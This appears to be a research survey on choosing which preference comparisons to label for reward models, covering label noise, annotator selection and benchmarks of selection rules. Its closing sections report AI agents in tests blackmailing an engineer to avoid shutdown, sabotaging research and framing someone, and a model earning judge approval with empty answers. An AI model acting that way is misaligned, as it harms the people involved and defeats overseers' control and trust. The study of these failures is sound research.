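The number of states is another obstacle. In the 10 × 10 grid, updating the probabilities took about five minutes per query on a single processor thread. A language model's state includes the whole conversation and every file it can open, so nobody could list the states, let alone find the best policy for each plausible reward.

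The team could instead use the same kind of approximation as for IDRL, using the heads that DivDis trains as the plausible rewards. A starting point where the heads rank very different attempts by the current assistant highest would be a good place to ask for a demonstration. If none of the attempts includes the right behaviour, the heads may all rank the same bad one highest. A contractor could still demonstrate the right behaviour there, so the team should also collect some demonstrations from randomly chosen starting points.

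## Fresh situations or repeat labels: human error and cost

A method that selects situations where the model is unsure often selects ones where people are unsure too. Hachey, Alex and Becker, in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, studied people marking names in astronomy texts. The annotators agreed less and needed more time per word on the passages that active selection picked. A team using such a method therefore has to decide how many labels to collect for new situations and how many to collect as second opinions on old ones.

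### Harder questions, noisier answers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured how often its researchers agreed on which of two summaries of an online post was better. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time when one came from an early model and the other was written by a person.

If two people make independent errors at the same rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so these figures correspond to error rates of about 23% and 11%. If each answer is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a label gives 1 − H(e) bits of information about which is better, where H is the entropy formula used for information gain. That is 0.23 bits for the hard comparisons and 0.49 for the easy ones, so a hard comparison has to matter about twice as much to be equally worth labeling.

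The Bradley-Terry model accounts for people disagreeing when two options are almost equally good. Errors it doesn't account for, such as a contractor overlooking who owns a file, do more harm.

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated wrong labels on three small classification datasets to test whether errors on hard examples cancel the benefit of uncertainty sampling. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random choice by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the learning curve. On one dataset, at most of the error rates tested, concentrating the errors on hard examples cut this advantage by about one point more than spreading them evenly did. Concentrating them made no clear difference on the other two datasets, and the average advantage never turned negative, even with 30% of labels wrong. But the simulation kept every example's error rate below 45%, so it didn't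 include questions that most people get wrong.

A question that is hard for the model can be easy for people. A reward model may be uncertain whether to prefer deleting the colleague's files or asking first, while nearly every contractor who can see whose files they are prefers asking first. Information gain ranks such questions highly, but it will overrate questions that people find hard if the team assumes the same error rate for every question.

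### One label each, or three

Suppose each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if at least two of the labels are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

| Plan | Labels per situation | Chance of a wrong result | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Two labels, and a third if they disagree | 2.32 on average | 10.4% | 0.22 bits |
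| Majority of three | 3 | 10.4% | 0.17 bits |

Keeping the vote counts raises the last figure only to 0.20 bits, even though training can then treat a 3–0 result as stronger than a 2–1 result. Labeling new situations is therefore better than repeating labels when errors are random. The team's 467 labels for pressured tasks could cover 467 tasks once or 155 tasks three times. A reward model also learns across similar tasks, so correct labels on some of them can partly make up for a wrong label on another.

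In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That is close to the 78% or so expected if errors were independent and the researchers made mistakes as often as the labellers. The project still usually collected one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons. Dropping labels people were unsure about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with others didn't help. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise got the best results from 2,000 comparisons with a range of agreement levels, and the worst from low-agreement comparisons alone.

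### When a repeat is worth more

Repeating labels can make sense when each new situation costs money to prepare. If labels are wrong 20% of the time and preparing a situation costs more than about three-quarters as much as a label, three labels per situation (with the vote counts kept) give more information for the money than one. A dummy account could easily cost more than that to prepare. But the team has already built more pressured tasks than it can label, so preparation costs give it little reason to repeat labels.

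Repeats are also useful in a checking set. If the reward model picks the better answer in 90% of situations, it would score only 74% against single labels with 20% error (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and 82% against majorities of three such labels. If the team knew the error rate exactly, it could correct for it, and 300 single labels would give a slightly more precise estimate than 100 majorities (a standard error of 4.2 points instead of 4.9). But the team can estimate random error only by asking for some judgements more than once, and the rate may differ between recipes and pressured tasks. Second labels on 50 situations would measure agreement with a standard error of about 7 points.

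*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images and text, used the majority vote of three annotators to label each item. Its developers raised agreement by telling annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. *RMB* (2024), another test of reward models, reports agreement of 70% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. To evaluate AI judges, its developers kept only comparisons on which all three annotators agreed. If each annotator made random errors 20% of the time, this rule would keep 52% of comparisons, and 1.5% of those would have a wrong label. It would also remove many hard cases, so the judges' 76% to 98% agreement with these labels may overstate how well they do on difficult questions.

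A single mistake can also have an unusually large effect. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, AI judges saw up to eight examples from a trusted set before labelling a new comparison, so one wrong example could affect many later labels. Taking the majority of five labels would cut a 20% error rate to 5.8%. The extra labels are worth paying for when the team will reuse the set or when the decision is about an irreversible action.

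A team can relabel only the examples whose labels look wrong. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) found that its method of doing this performed about as well as the alternatives when annotators erred 10% of the time, but clearly better when they erred 50% of the time.

### Errors that most people share

Suppose contractors see only the message "I've freed up the space", and 70% of them prefer it to a question about permissions. The majority vote of three contractors would be wrong 78% of the time. Repeat labels make this kind of error worse, and labels on new situations of the same kind would contain it too.

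Checking the model with the same contractors wouldn't reveal the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that such a test shows only that the system fits those labellers, and that training rewards it for exploiting their quirks. The team has to change what the contractors see, the instructions they get, or which people it asks. Discussion may also help. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, although people can also persuade one another of a wrong answer.

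### When people disagree about what is better

Annotators can disagree without making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each comparison. Annotators disagreed on 39% of comparisons in one and 24% in the other. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, in a comparison of two answers about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

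Asking the same person again helps to separate inconsistency from a difference in values. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the researchers repeated six dilemmas in every session, changing only the order of the patients and their features. In the larger study, which analysed 52 people, participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time in uncontroversial dilemmas and 12% to 14% in controversial ones. These departures took longer on average than the usual answers (11 to 14 seconds, compared with 9 to 10), so haste doesn't seem to explain them. Participants' answers were least stable when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority.

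In one dilemma, the answers split 53% to 47%, but the average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Someone choosing at random would have done so about 60% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from people with fairly steady, opposite views, so collecting more labels would not remove it.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Answers changed 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when a dilemma involved more trade-offs. Models were less accurate at predicting the choices of participants whose answers were less stable. Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Because a changed answer can come from reflection or from tiredness, and an average of the old and new answers may represent neither view, the team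 should ask contractors why they reversed a judgement.

*Consistency is Key* (2023) found this problem outside moral dilemmas too, with annotators contradicting their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Majority voting hides minority views. If 30% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, that answer wins 22% of majority votes among three people and 10% among nine. Training on every individual label keeps the 70–30 split in the data, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a reward gap of 0.85. But a policy that only maximises this reward would still give everyone the majority's answer.

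Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every label. They propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer, which was better at identifying divisive comparisons. The developer must still decide how to handle those disagreements. If users disagree about answer length, an assistant can learn which of them want short answers, but if they disagree about deleting a colleague's files, the colleague's claim to the files doesn't depend on how many users would delete them.

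### Experts, lay people and AI judges

Suppose a pharmacist makes errors on 5% of medical comparisons and a layperson on 20%. If the errors are random, the pharmacist's label provides 0.71 bits of information and the layperson's 0.28, so the pharmacist's is worth up to about 2.6 times the price. But if most laypeople share a misconception about the medicine, no number of their labels can replace the pharmacist's.

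Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between accurate labels and cheaper, less reliable ones. A small language model supplied the cheap labels, which the researchers priced at a tenth of an accurate one. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the cheap labels followed by the accurate ones, using tasks with two possible answers. The best mix depended on the budget:

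- With enough money for at most 64 accurate labels, it was best to buy only cheap ones.
- With enough for about 256 to 512, a combination was best. At 257, about 90% of the labels in the best mix were cheap.
- With enough for well over 1,000, it was best to buy only accurate ones.

In the middle range, collecting accurate labels for the examples where the model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, though the margins of error overlap. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. These tasks had known answers that the larger model could largely work out from its pretraining, so the thresholds may not apply to contested values.

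In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) automated the choice of which comparisons go to people and which go to an AI judge. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mix of human and AI labels, then searched for the mix with the best predicted performance. Reward models trained on the chosen mixes performed better than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns.

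The team could send 538 of its 638 everyday comparisons to an AI judge and keep 100 for people, partly to check the judge. At a tenth of the price per label, this would save the cost of about 484 human labels. The savings would pay for people to label all of the roughly 333 unlabelled pressured tasks in the pool, plus about 151 repeats. The team shouldn't send pressured tasks to the judge just because its confidence is high, since a judge that scores only helpfulness would rate deleting the files as better with high confidence.

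### Choosing the question and the person together

Some methods choose who answers each question as well as which questions to ask. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) considers labellers with different accuracies, such as technicians who classify warranty claims. Its method assigns one person to each item to minimise the largest expected error, and it had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy in most tests. But it assumes that people find an item harder when the model is less certain about it, which is wrong for the shared folder.

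Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the D-criterion to pairs of questions and annotators. Each annotator has a reliability β for each topic, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. A comparison then contributes

β² × p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

to the information matrix. At each step, the method picks the question and annotator that most increase the matrix's determinant, collects the label, and updates the reward estimate.

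The most reliable annotator is provably not always the most informative. When the reward gap between two answers is 1, a highly reliable annotator (β = 5) provides 0.17 units of information about the size of the gap, while a less reliable one (β = 1) provides 0.20. This is because the more reliable annotator almost always picks the better answer, whether the gap is 1 or 2. The difference matters when a team wants to measure how much better one answer is. If the team only wants to know which answer is better, the most reliable annotator is still the best choice.

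In their main experiment, they grouped PRISM's participants into 14 types and its questions into 22 topics, then trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons. The table shows the average score that people gave the answers each reward model picked from two to four candidates.

| What the method chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotator only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
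| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Question only | 68.4 | 68.4 |

Choosing both worked best, but the gain over random choice was at most about one point, and choosing only the question did slightly worse than random. PRISM records one participant's scores for each conversation, so the experiment couldn't show how a different person would have answered the same question.

The method also assumes that everyone shares the same reward and differs only in reliability. Suppose one contractor always objects to deleting other people's files and the rest usually don't. The model would count those objections as evidence of low reliability, and the method would tend to ask that contractor less often about such tasks.

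## Does active selection beat random choice in language models?

Methods that choose queries by expected information are meant to learn more from each label than random choice does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the first large experiments on learning from comparisons, gave reason to doubt that they do. The experiment trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Three reward models predicted which clip a person would prefer. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three predictions varied most.

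Christiano and colleagues also tried choosing pairs at random, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, all matching the true score. On some tasks, random choice did better than their disagreement rule, which they called a crude approximation. They suggested that later work estimate the value of each answer instead. Collecting every label at the start of training hurt performance much more than choosing pairs at random. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

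Later work on control tasks is slightly more favorable to active selection. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from querying the most uncertain pairs, although uniform sampling recovered most of the achievable return. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that the advantage depends on the number of labels. In one simulated running task that started with 50 labels, disagreement queries led to a score of 41.6, compared with 34.2 for random queries. The advantage was smaller with 25 starting labels, probably because these were too few to train a useful ensemble. It was also smaller with 100, which were enough to train a good reward model without active selection.

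### Favourable results in language models

BAL-PM, from Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, scores each candidate comparison by

(information gain about the reward model) + β × (entropy of the chosen prompts)

The first term is the BALD score. The second, weighted by β, is larger for prompts with few chosen prompts nearby in embedding space. The method updates the second term after every pick, so it can build a varied batch without retraining the reward model each time.

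The researchers reused human judgements from an earlier project on summarising Reddit posts. They hid the labels on 92,858 comparisons and revealed each one only when a method selected that comparison. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict held-out human judgements equally well. BALD alone did no better than random choice. Only about 70% of the prompts in each BALD batch were distinct, compared with nearly all of those in each BAL-PM batch.

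This pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, each appearing in six or seven comparisons on average, which gives an advantage to a method that avoids repetition. The team's pool has no exact repeats, but its many near-copies of the same dummy folder could give BAL-PM a similar advantage. Melo and colleagues warn that the method may also favour nonsensical prompts if their embeddings are widely scattered, a problem it shares with farthest-first selection.

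ActiveDPO, from Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, uses the language model's own gradients. The gradient of an answer's reward describes how the reward would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Let g be the difference between the gradients for two answers to the same prompt, and let V be the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs already chosen. The method picks the pair with the largest value of

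gᵀV⁻¹g

This score has the same form as the variance of a predicted reward gap in optimal design, but it uses gradients instead of fixed features. A pair scores highly if training on it would change the model in a direction that earlier pairs have barely covered.

The researchers tested ActiveDPO, an active selection method, on summarising posts and writing long answers to questions, using models with 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 1,000 prompts, had the current model write three answers to each, and selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs of answers for labelling. ActiveDPO generally led to higher average rewards than random choice and two other active methods, though all the methods finished with similar rewards in one test. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the experiment shows how efficiently each method learned that model's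 preferences.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the rival methods in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* and reported that it improved both the speed of learning and the final result. In the ActiveDPO tests, the method did well on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma but did worse than random choice on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Lin and colleagues also trained two versions of Gemma on different starting data and found that the set of comparisons that worked best for one worked worst for the other. A selection rule that helps one model may therefore need to be tested again before it is used on another.

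Other favourable results include *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023), which reports a gain of over 13% relative to its baselines with a limited label budget. The D-criterion methods that Shen and colleagues tested also did well, again with reward models instead of annotators.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Most of these methods choose a prompt and its answers together. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, rank the prompts alone, which makes their result more relevant to the choice of situation. For each prompt, the current model writes several answers, and a reward model gives the probability p that each answer would beat each other one. The *preference variance* is the average of

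(p − 1/2)²

over all the pairs. It is near zero if the answers are about equally good.

Suppose the team's assistant deletes the colleague's files in half of its attempts and stops to ask in the other half. A reward model that scores only helpfulness gives deletion an 88% chance of being preferred, so the preference variance is about 0.07. With the 4-point penalty, the chance falls to 12%, but the variance is the same. The measure can therefore flag the shared folder even if the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. But it would miss the folder if the assistant always deleted the files, or if the reward model had learned a penalty of only 2 points and scored the two answers equally.

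Guo and colleagues prove that training on a prompt with DPO changes the model by at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. This is a reason to skip prompts with very low variance, but an upper limit doesn't guarantee that training on high-variance prompts is useful.

In their experiments, high-variance prompts led to better scores on two chat benchmarks than random or low-variance ones. Selection still worked when the reward model that guided it had only 1 or 3 billion parameters. In another test, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts, with its original labels. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them. The researchers describe those labels as human, but the dataset's title calls them AI feedback.

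### Nine ways to pick two answers

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, made the broadest comparison. They gave nine selection rules the same UltraFeedback prompts, so the rules differed only in which two answers to each prompt they chose. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each answer the prompt.
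2. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimates the quality of every answer. The average of their estimates is the predicted quality, and the spread measures the uncertainty.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers.
4. An AI judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the higher average wins.
5. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble trains on the new labels.

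Four of the rules don't use the ensemble, so they skip the steps that involve it. The researchers then used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the average gain on four benchmarks (mathematics, following instructions, factual knowledge and general chat) and the gain on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. All scores run from 0 to 1. The quality gap is the average difference between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected answers.

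| Rule | Answers it picks | Quality gap | Gain on four benchmarks | Gain in reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random answers, and one of the other three | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| InfoMax | The two whose comparison is most uncertain | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | Two that both look likely to be the best | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
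| MaxMinLCB | A reliably strong answer and its toughest rival | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all 30 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large Qwen model and one from a small one | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | One that looks likely to be the best and one the worst | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

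InfoMax selects purely by uncertainty, and its benchmark gain was about a third of random choice's. It was slightly ahead in reward modelling, but its lead of 0.019 was below the 0.02 threshold under which the researchers treat differences as noise. DeltaUCB beat random choice on both measures. A DPO-trained model using 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed one using 60,000 randomly chosen comparisons.

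Some of DeltaUCB's advantage over random choice is unreliable. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, its average gains were 0.101 on the benchmarks and 0.282 in reward modelling, where random choice gained almost as much (0.278). Much of DeltaUCB's benchmark gain also came from the chat test, in which an AI judge compares answers. DeltaUCB raised that score by 0.281 and random choice by 0.077, but their gains on following instructions were about the same, at 0.025 for DeltaUCB and 0.028 for random choice.

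### Why large quality gaps taught more

InfoMax chose a disproportionate number of answers from small, old models. Those models often write bad answers but occasionally write good ones, so the ensemble's predictions for them were uncertain. Its predictions were confident for the newest large models, which almost always scored well. As a result, even the *preferred* answers in InfoMax's dataset averaged only 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for random choice, and DPO trained the model to write more like those answers. DTS and MaxMinLCB had the opposite problem. They compared excellent answers with other excellent answers, so the label often depended on a small difference.

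DRTS and DeltaUCB pair a strong answer with a much weaker one, which gives DPO a good example to move the model towards and a clear mistake to move it away from. DPO can improve a model a great deal by training it on preferences the team already knows, even though those labels carry little information. If the ensemble is already 99% sure which answer will win, for example, the judge's label carries at most 0.08 bits.

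DeltaQwen assumes that the large model's answer is always better, so it needs no judgements. It had the highest benchmark gain but produced by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the narrow range of answers that two models from one family can supply.

The team could therefore create many of its easy comparisons automatically and reserve its contractors for cases where the better answer is in doubt or the reward model may be wrong. A rule like DeltaUCB could still help find cases where the reward model may be wrong. If every member of the ensemble scores only helpfulness, they all predict that deleting the colleague's files is much the better response. InfoMax might skip that pair because the predictions show little uncertainty, but DeltaUCB would be likely to select it because the predicted gap is large, and a contractor could then correct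 the prediction.

The benefit depends on having some bad answers to choose from. In a separate test, DRTS gained 0.112 when it could choose among all 30 models' answers but only 0.017 with the 15 largest models, which is less than random choice gained with the full set. With the five largest and five smallest, it gained 0.090. The benefit also depends on the training method. DeltaUCB's lead over random choice shrank to 0.003 with IPO and 0.009 with SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that use different loss functions. With IPO, training on InfoMax's data left the model much worse than before, and its mathematics score fell almost to zero.

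### When random choice did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule adapted from Muldrew and colleagues' method. At each step, the current model writes several answers to each prompt. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the model gives its own answers the lowest average log probability. From these, it selects the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward, which DPO calculates from how far training has changed each answer's probability.

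The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. They used automated judges ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5, and ran each combination with three random seeds. They measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, and how much training changed the model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

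Neither active selection nor random choice was consistently better. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six that used a GPT-5 judge, although many of the differences were no larger than the noise. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66% after training on selected ones. However, the model's benchmark accuracy rose slightly more with selected pairs.

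Selection also made each cycle of querying and updating take about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. That is a long delay when an automated judge supplies the labels. For a team that pays contractors, three extra minutes of computing would be well worth it if they saved even a few judgements, but in these experiments the selection rule didn't reliably save any.

Active selection's clearest benefit was preventing some models from collapsing. With a safety-focused judge, training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on random harmlessness pairs lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, so one of the three runs probably failed badly. Training on selected pairs left accuracy almost unchanged. The same contrast appeared with the weak judge, for both Gemma and the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

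On UltraFeedback, active selection gave no such protection. With the weak judge, Llama lost an average of 9.4 points when trained on selected pairs and gained 1.1 when trained on random ones. With a stronger reward model, Gemma and Qwen3 each lost more than 9 points under both methods. Three runs per combination are too few to show that active selection makes training safer.

A model's win rate can also rise while its answers become useless. As one Gemma model trained with the safety-focused judge, its average answer shrank from 206 characters to none, while its win rate rose above 70%. An empty answer is harmless, and the judge rewarded it. A team that compared selection methods by that win rate alone could pick the one that most quickly trained its model to give empty answers.

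### Two kinds of large gap

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested looks for large gaps, as DeltaUCB does, but it measures them differently. When DPO trains on a comparison, it multiplies the size of the update by

1 − 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

where the gap is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training, every gap is zero and the multiplier is 0.5. If the model later ranks the preferred answer 3 points higher, the multiplier falls to 0.05. If it ranks the rejected answer 3 points higher, the multiplier rises to 0.95.

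Selecting for large implicit gaps therefore picks out both the model's most confident mistakes and the comparisons it has already learned. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is why Muldrew and colleagues' method did well on Llama 2 in the first round, when mistakes were common, and badly in later rounds. DeltaUCB avoids the problem because it measures gaps with a separate ensemble. When DPO training starts on the finished dataset, the model's own implicit gaps are all zero, however much the two answers in a pair differ in quality.

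The candidate answers also came from different models. DeltaUCB could pair an answer from one of the best open models with one from a model a thousandth of its size. Oh and colleagues took both answers from the model in training, so even the largest gap in quality between them might be small. They suggest that random pairs of a model's own answers are already so relevant to its current behaviour that selection can add little.

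### Comparisons that are too difficult

A model may also be unable to learn from the comparisons that are hardest for it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by splitting a dataset of comparisons in half, training a model with DPO on one half, and calculating its loss on each comparison in the other. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the results. The difficulty ranking was similar across models and random seeds.

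Adding the most difficult comparisons to the training data lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Training without them raised it by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. For UltraFeedback, this meant discarding half the data. Most of the benefit came from removing the hard comparisons, and presenting the rest in order of difficulty made little difference.

Model size explains the harm from hard examples better than wrong labels do. In tests with Qwen models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. People and AI judges do make more errors on hard cases, but when Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of one dataset, performance still fell. This is evidence against most of those labels being wrong, though reversing them all would also spoil the correct ones.

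Rules that seek uncertainty may pick comparisons like these, much as the methods in Karamcheti and colleagues' experiments picked questions that the models could not learn to answer. The filter can't choose queries, because it needs the labels to calculate the loss. It could also remove the team's most valuable data. Suppose a reference model has learned only helpfulness and gives deletion an 88% chance of being preferred. If a contractor prefers stopping to ask, the comparison has a loss of 2.1, compared with 0.13 if the contractor had preferred deletion. The filter would therefore remove this comparison among the first, even though it corrects the wrong value. A team that uses such a filter should exempt pressured tasks or have someone read what the filter removes.

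### What differed between the experiments

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because each experiment asked a different question.

| Experiment | What the method chose | Candidates | Source of labels | Measure | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Prompt and answers | 92,858 existing comparisons | People, in an earlier project | Prediction of human choices | About a third fewer labels |
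| Lin and colleagues | Prompt and answers | 3,000 pairs per round, written by the model in training | Reward model | Score from the same reward model | Better |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts | Existing prompt datasets | Reward model or AI judge | Chat benchmarks | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Answers only | Answers from 30 models to each prompt | AI judge | Benchmarks for the trained model and for reward models | Large gaps better with DPO, uncertainty worse |
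| Oh and colleagues | Prompts, then answers | Several answers from the model in training | Reward models and GPT-5 | Win rate and standard benchmarks | No consistent gain |

A method could gain by avoiding repeats when the pool contained many of them, or by contrasting answers when their quality varied widely. Random choice was hardest to beat when the candidates all came from one model and the selection rule ignored diversity. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, selection by entropy and margin, and they suggest trying coverage-based and mixed methods. Their result counts against that rule but doesn't rule out methods like BAL-PM.

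The ranking of selection rules can also reverse depending on whether the data is used for DPO or to train a reward model. DeltaQwen was the best of the nine rules for DPO and the worst for reward modelling, while InfoMax was poor for DPO and roughly level with random choice for reward modelling. The team trains a reward model, so DPO results are only a partial guide for it. For its 2,000 comparisons, removing near-copies and making sure that the two answers really differ look safer than using a complicated uncertainty score.

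The selection formulas usually treat the reward model as roughly linear around its current estimate. Liu and colleagues say that nobody has fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

### Real people, larger models and new situations

Automated judges supplied most of the labels in these experiments. They don't get tired, and they answer confusing questions as readily as clear ones, so the experiments may miss the extra errors people make on the difficult cases that uncertainty-based methods select. Christiano and colleagues collected labels from people during training, but used simulated labels to compare selected queries with random ones. BAL-PM's test was more realistic because it used real human choices, though people had made them before the method selected anything. Handa and colleagues' study of news preferences asked people the selected questions directly,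 but it compared them with questions that GPT-4 chose and didn't train an assistant on the answers.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. BAL-PM saved 31% to 33% of the labels when its reward model used embeddings from models with 70 and 140 billion parameters, about the same as with 7 billion. But those models stayed frozen, and only small networks on top learned from the labels. Lin and colleagues observed that selection methods perform more similarly on larger models when the whole system is trained. Oh and colleagues leave open how selection would perform above 70 billion parameters, since a stronger model might need less help from it or respond to training differently.

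Few of these tests measured behaviour in kinds of situations missing from the training data. Melikidze and colleagues labelled every prompt, so their results can't show whether some prompts are more worth labelling than others. They list prompt selection as future work. Guo and colleagues did select prompts, but they evaluated the results on general chat benchmarks, where a rule about other people's files would hardly affect the scores.

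Melo and colleagues again came closest to such a test. They trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested them on 2,284 comparisons of summaries of news articles. BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels than random choice to predict with the same accuracy which news summaries people preferred, about twice its saving on Reddit posts. BALD, which had no advantage over random choice on Reddit, beat it on the news articles. Active selection may therefore matter more when the test situations differ from the training situations, although people were judging the quality of summaries in both sets of comparisons.

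## Which training situations made good behaviour carry over

Several studies from 2026 trained language models in one kind of situation and tested their honesty and willingness to break rules in another, so they are much closer to the team's problem than experiments on summaries or chat benchmarks.

### The gap between chat and tools

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models worked as agents in fictional companies. Some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic found the cause of this behaviour in its Claude 4 models and what reduced it.

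They considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, another part of training might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI. They now favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of chat conversations in which the model used no tools. Further harmlessness training also lowered the rate of misconduct, which is hard to reconcile with the first two explanations. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if the training had tied good conduct to the Claude character.

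Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that we should expect such a gap because agents work under different conditions. An agent reads long, messy inputs that may never state the morally important fact. It acts through tools over many steps, and the software around it shapes how it plans. In some experiments they cite, models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In another, standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary.

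The team would create the same gap if it drew its training situations from its logs, where pressured tasks make up 1% of use.

### Near-copies of the test

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged across three test scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). To fix this, Anthropic's researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like those in the test, each giving an AI agent a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system.

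Kutasov and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant never gave in to the temptation to misbehave, but the rate fell only to 15%. Choosing the transcripts by the score of the preference model used in RLHF worked even worse. They think this was because the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such settings. The team would probably have the same problem with a reward model trained on 20 comparisons of pressured tasks.

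The next experiment used the same situations with different answers. The researchers generated the answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to acknowledge uncertainty openly and stay within established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant had refused the bait in the earlier transcripts too, but now it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons instead of just doing the task. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the improvement didn't come from having more data. Expanding the dataset to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

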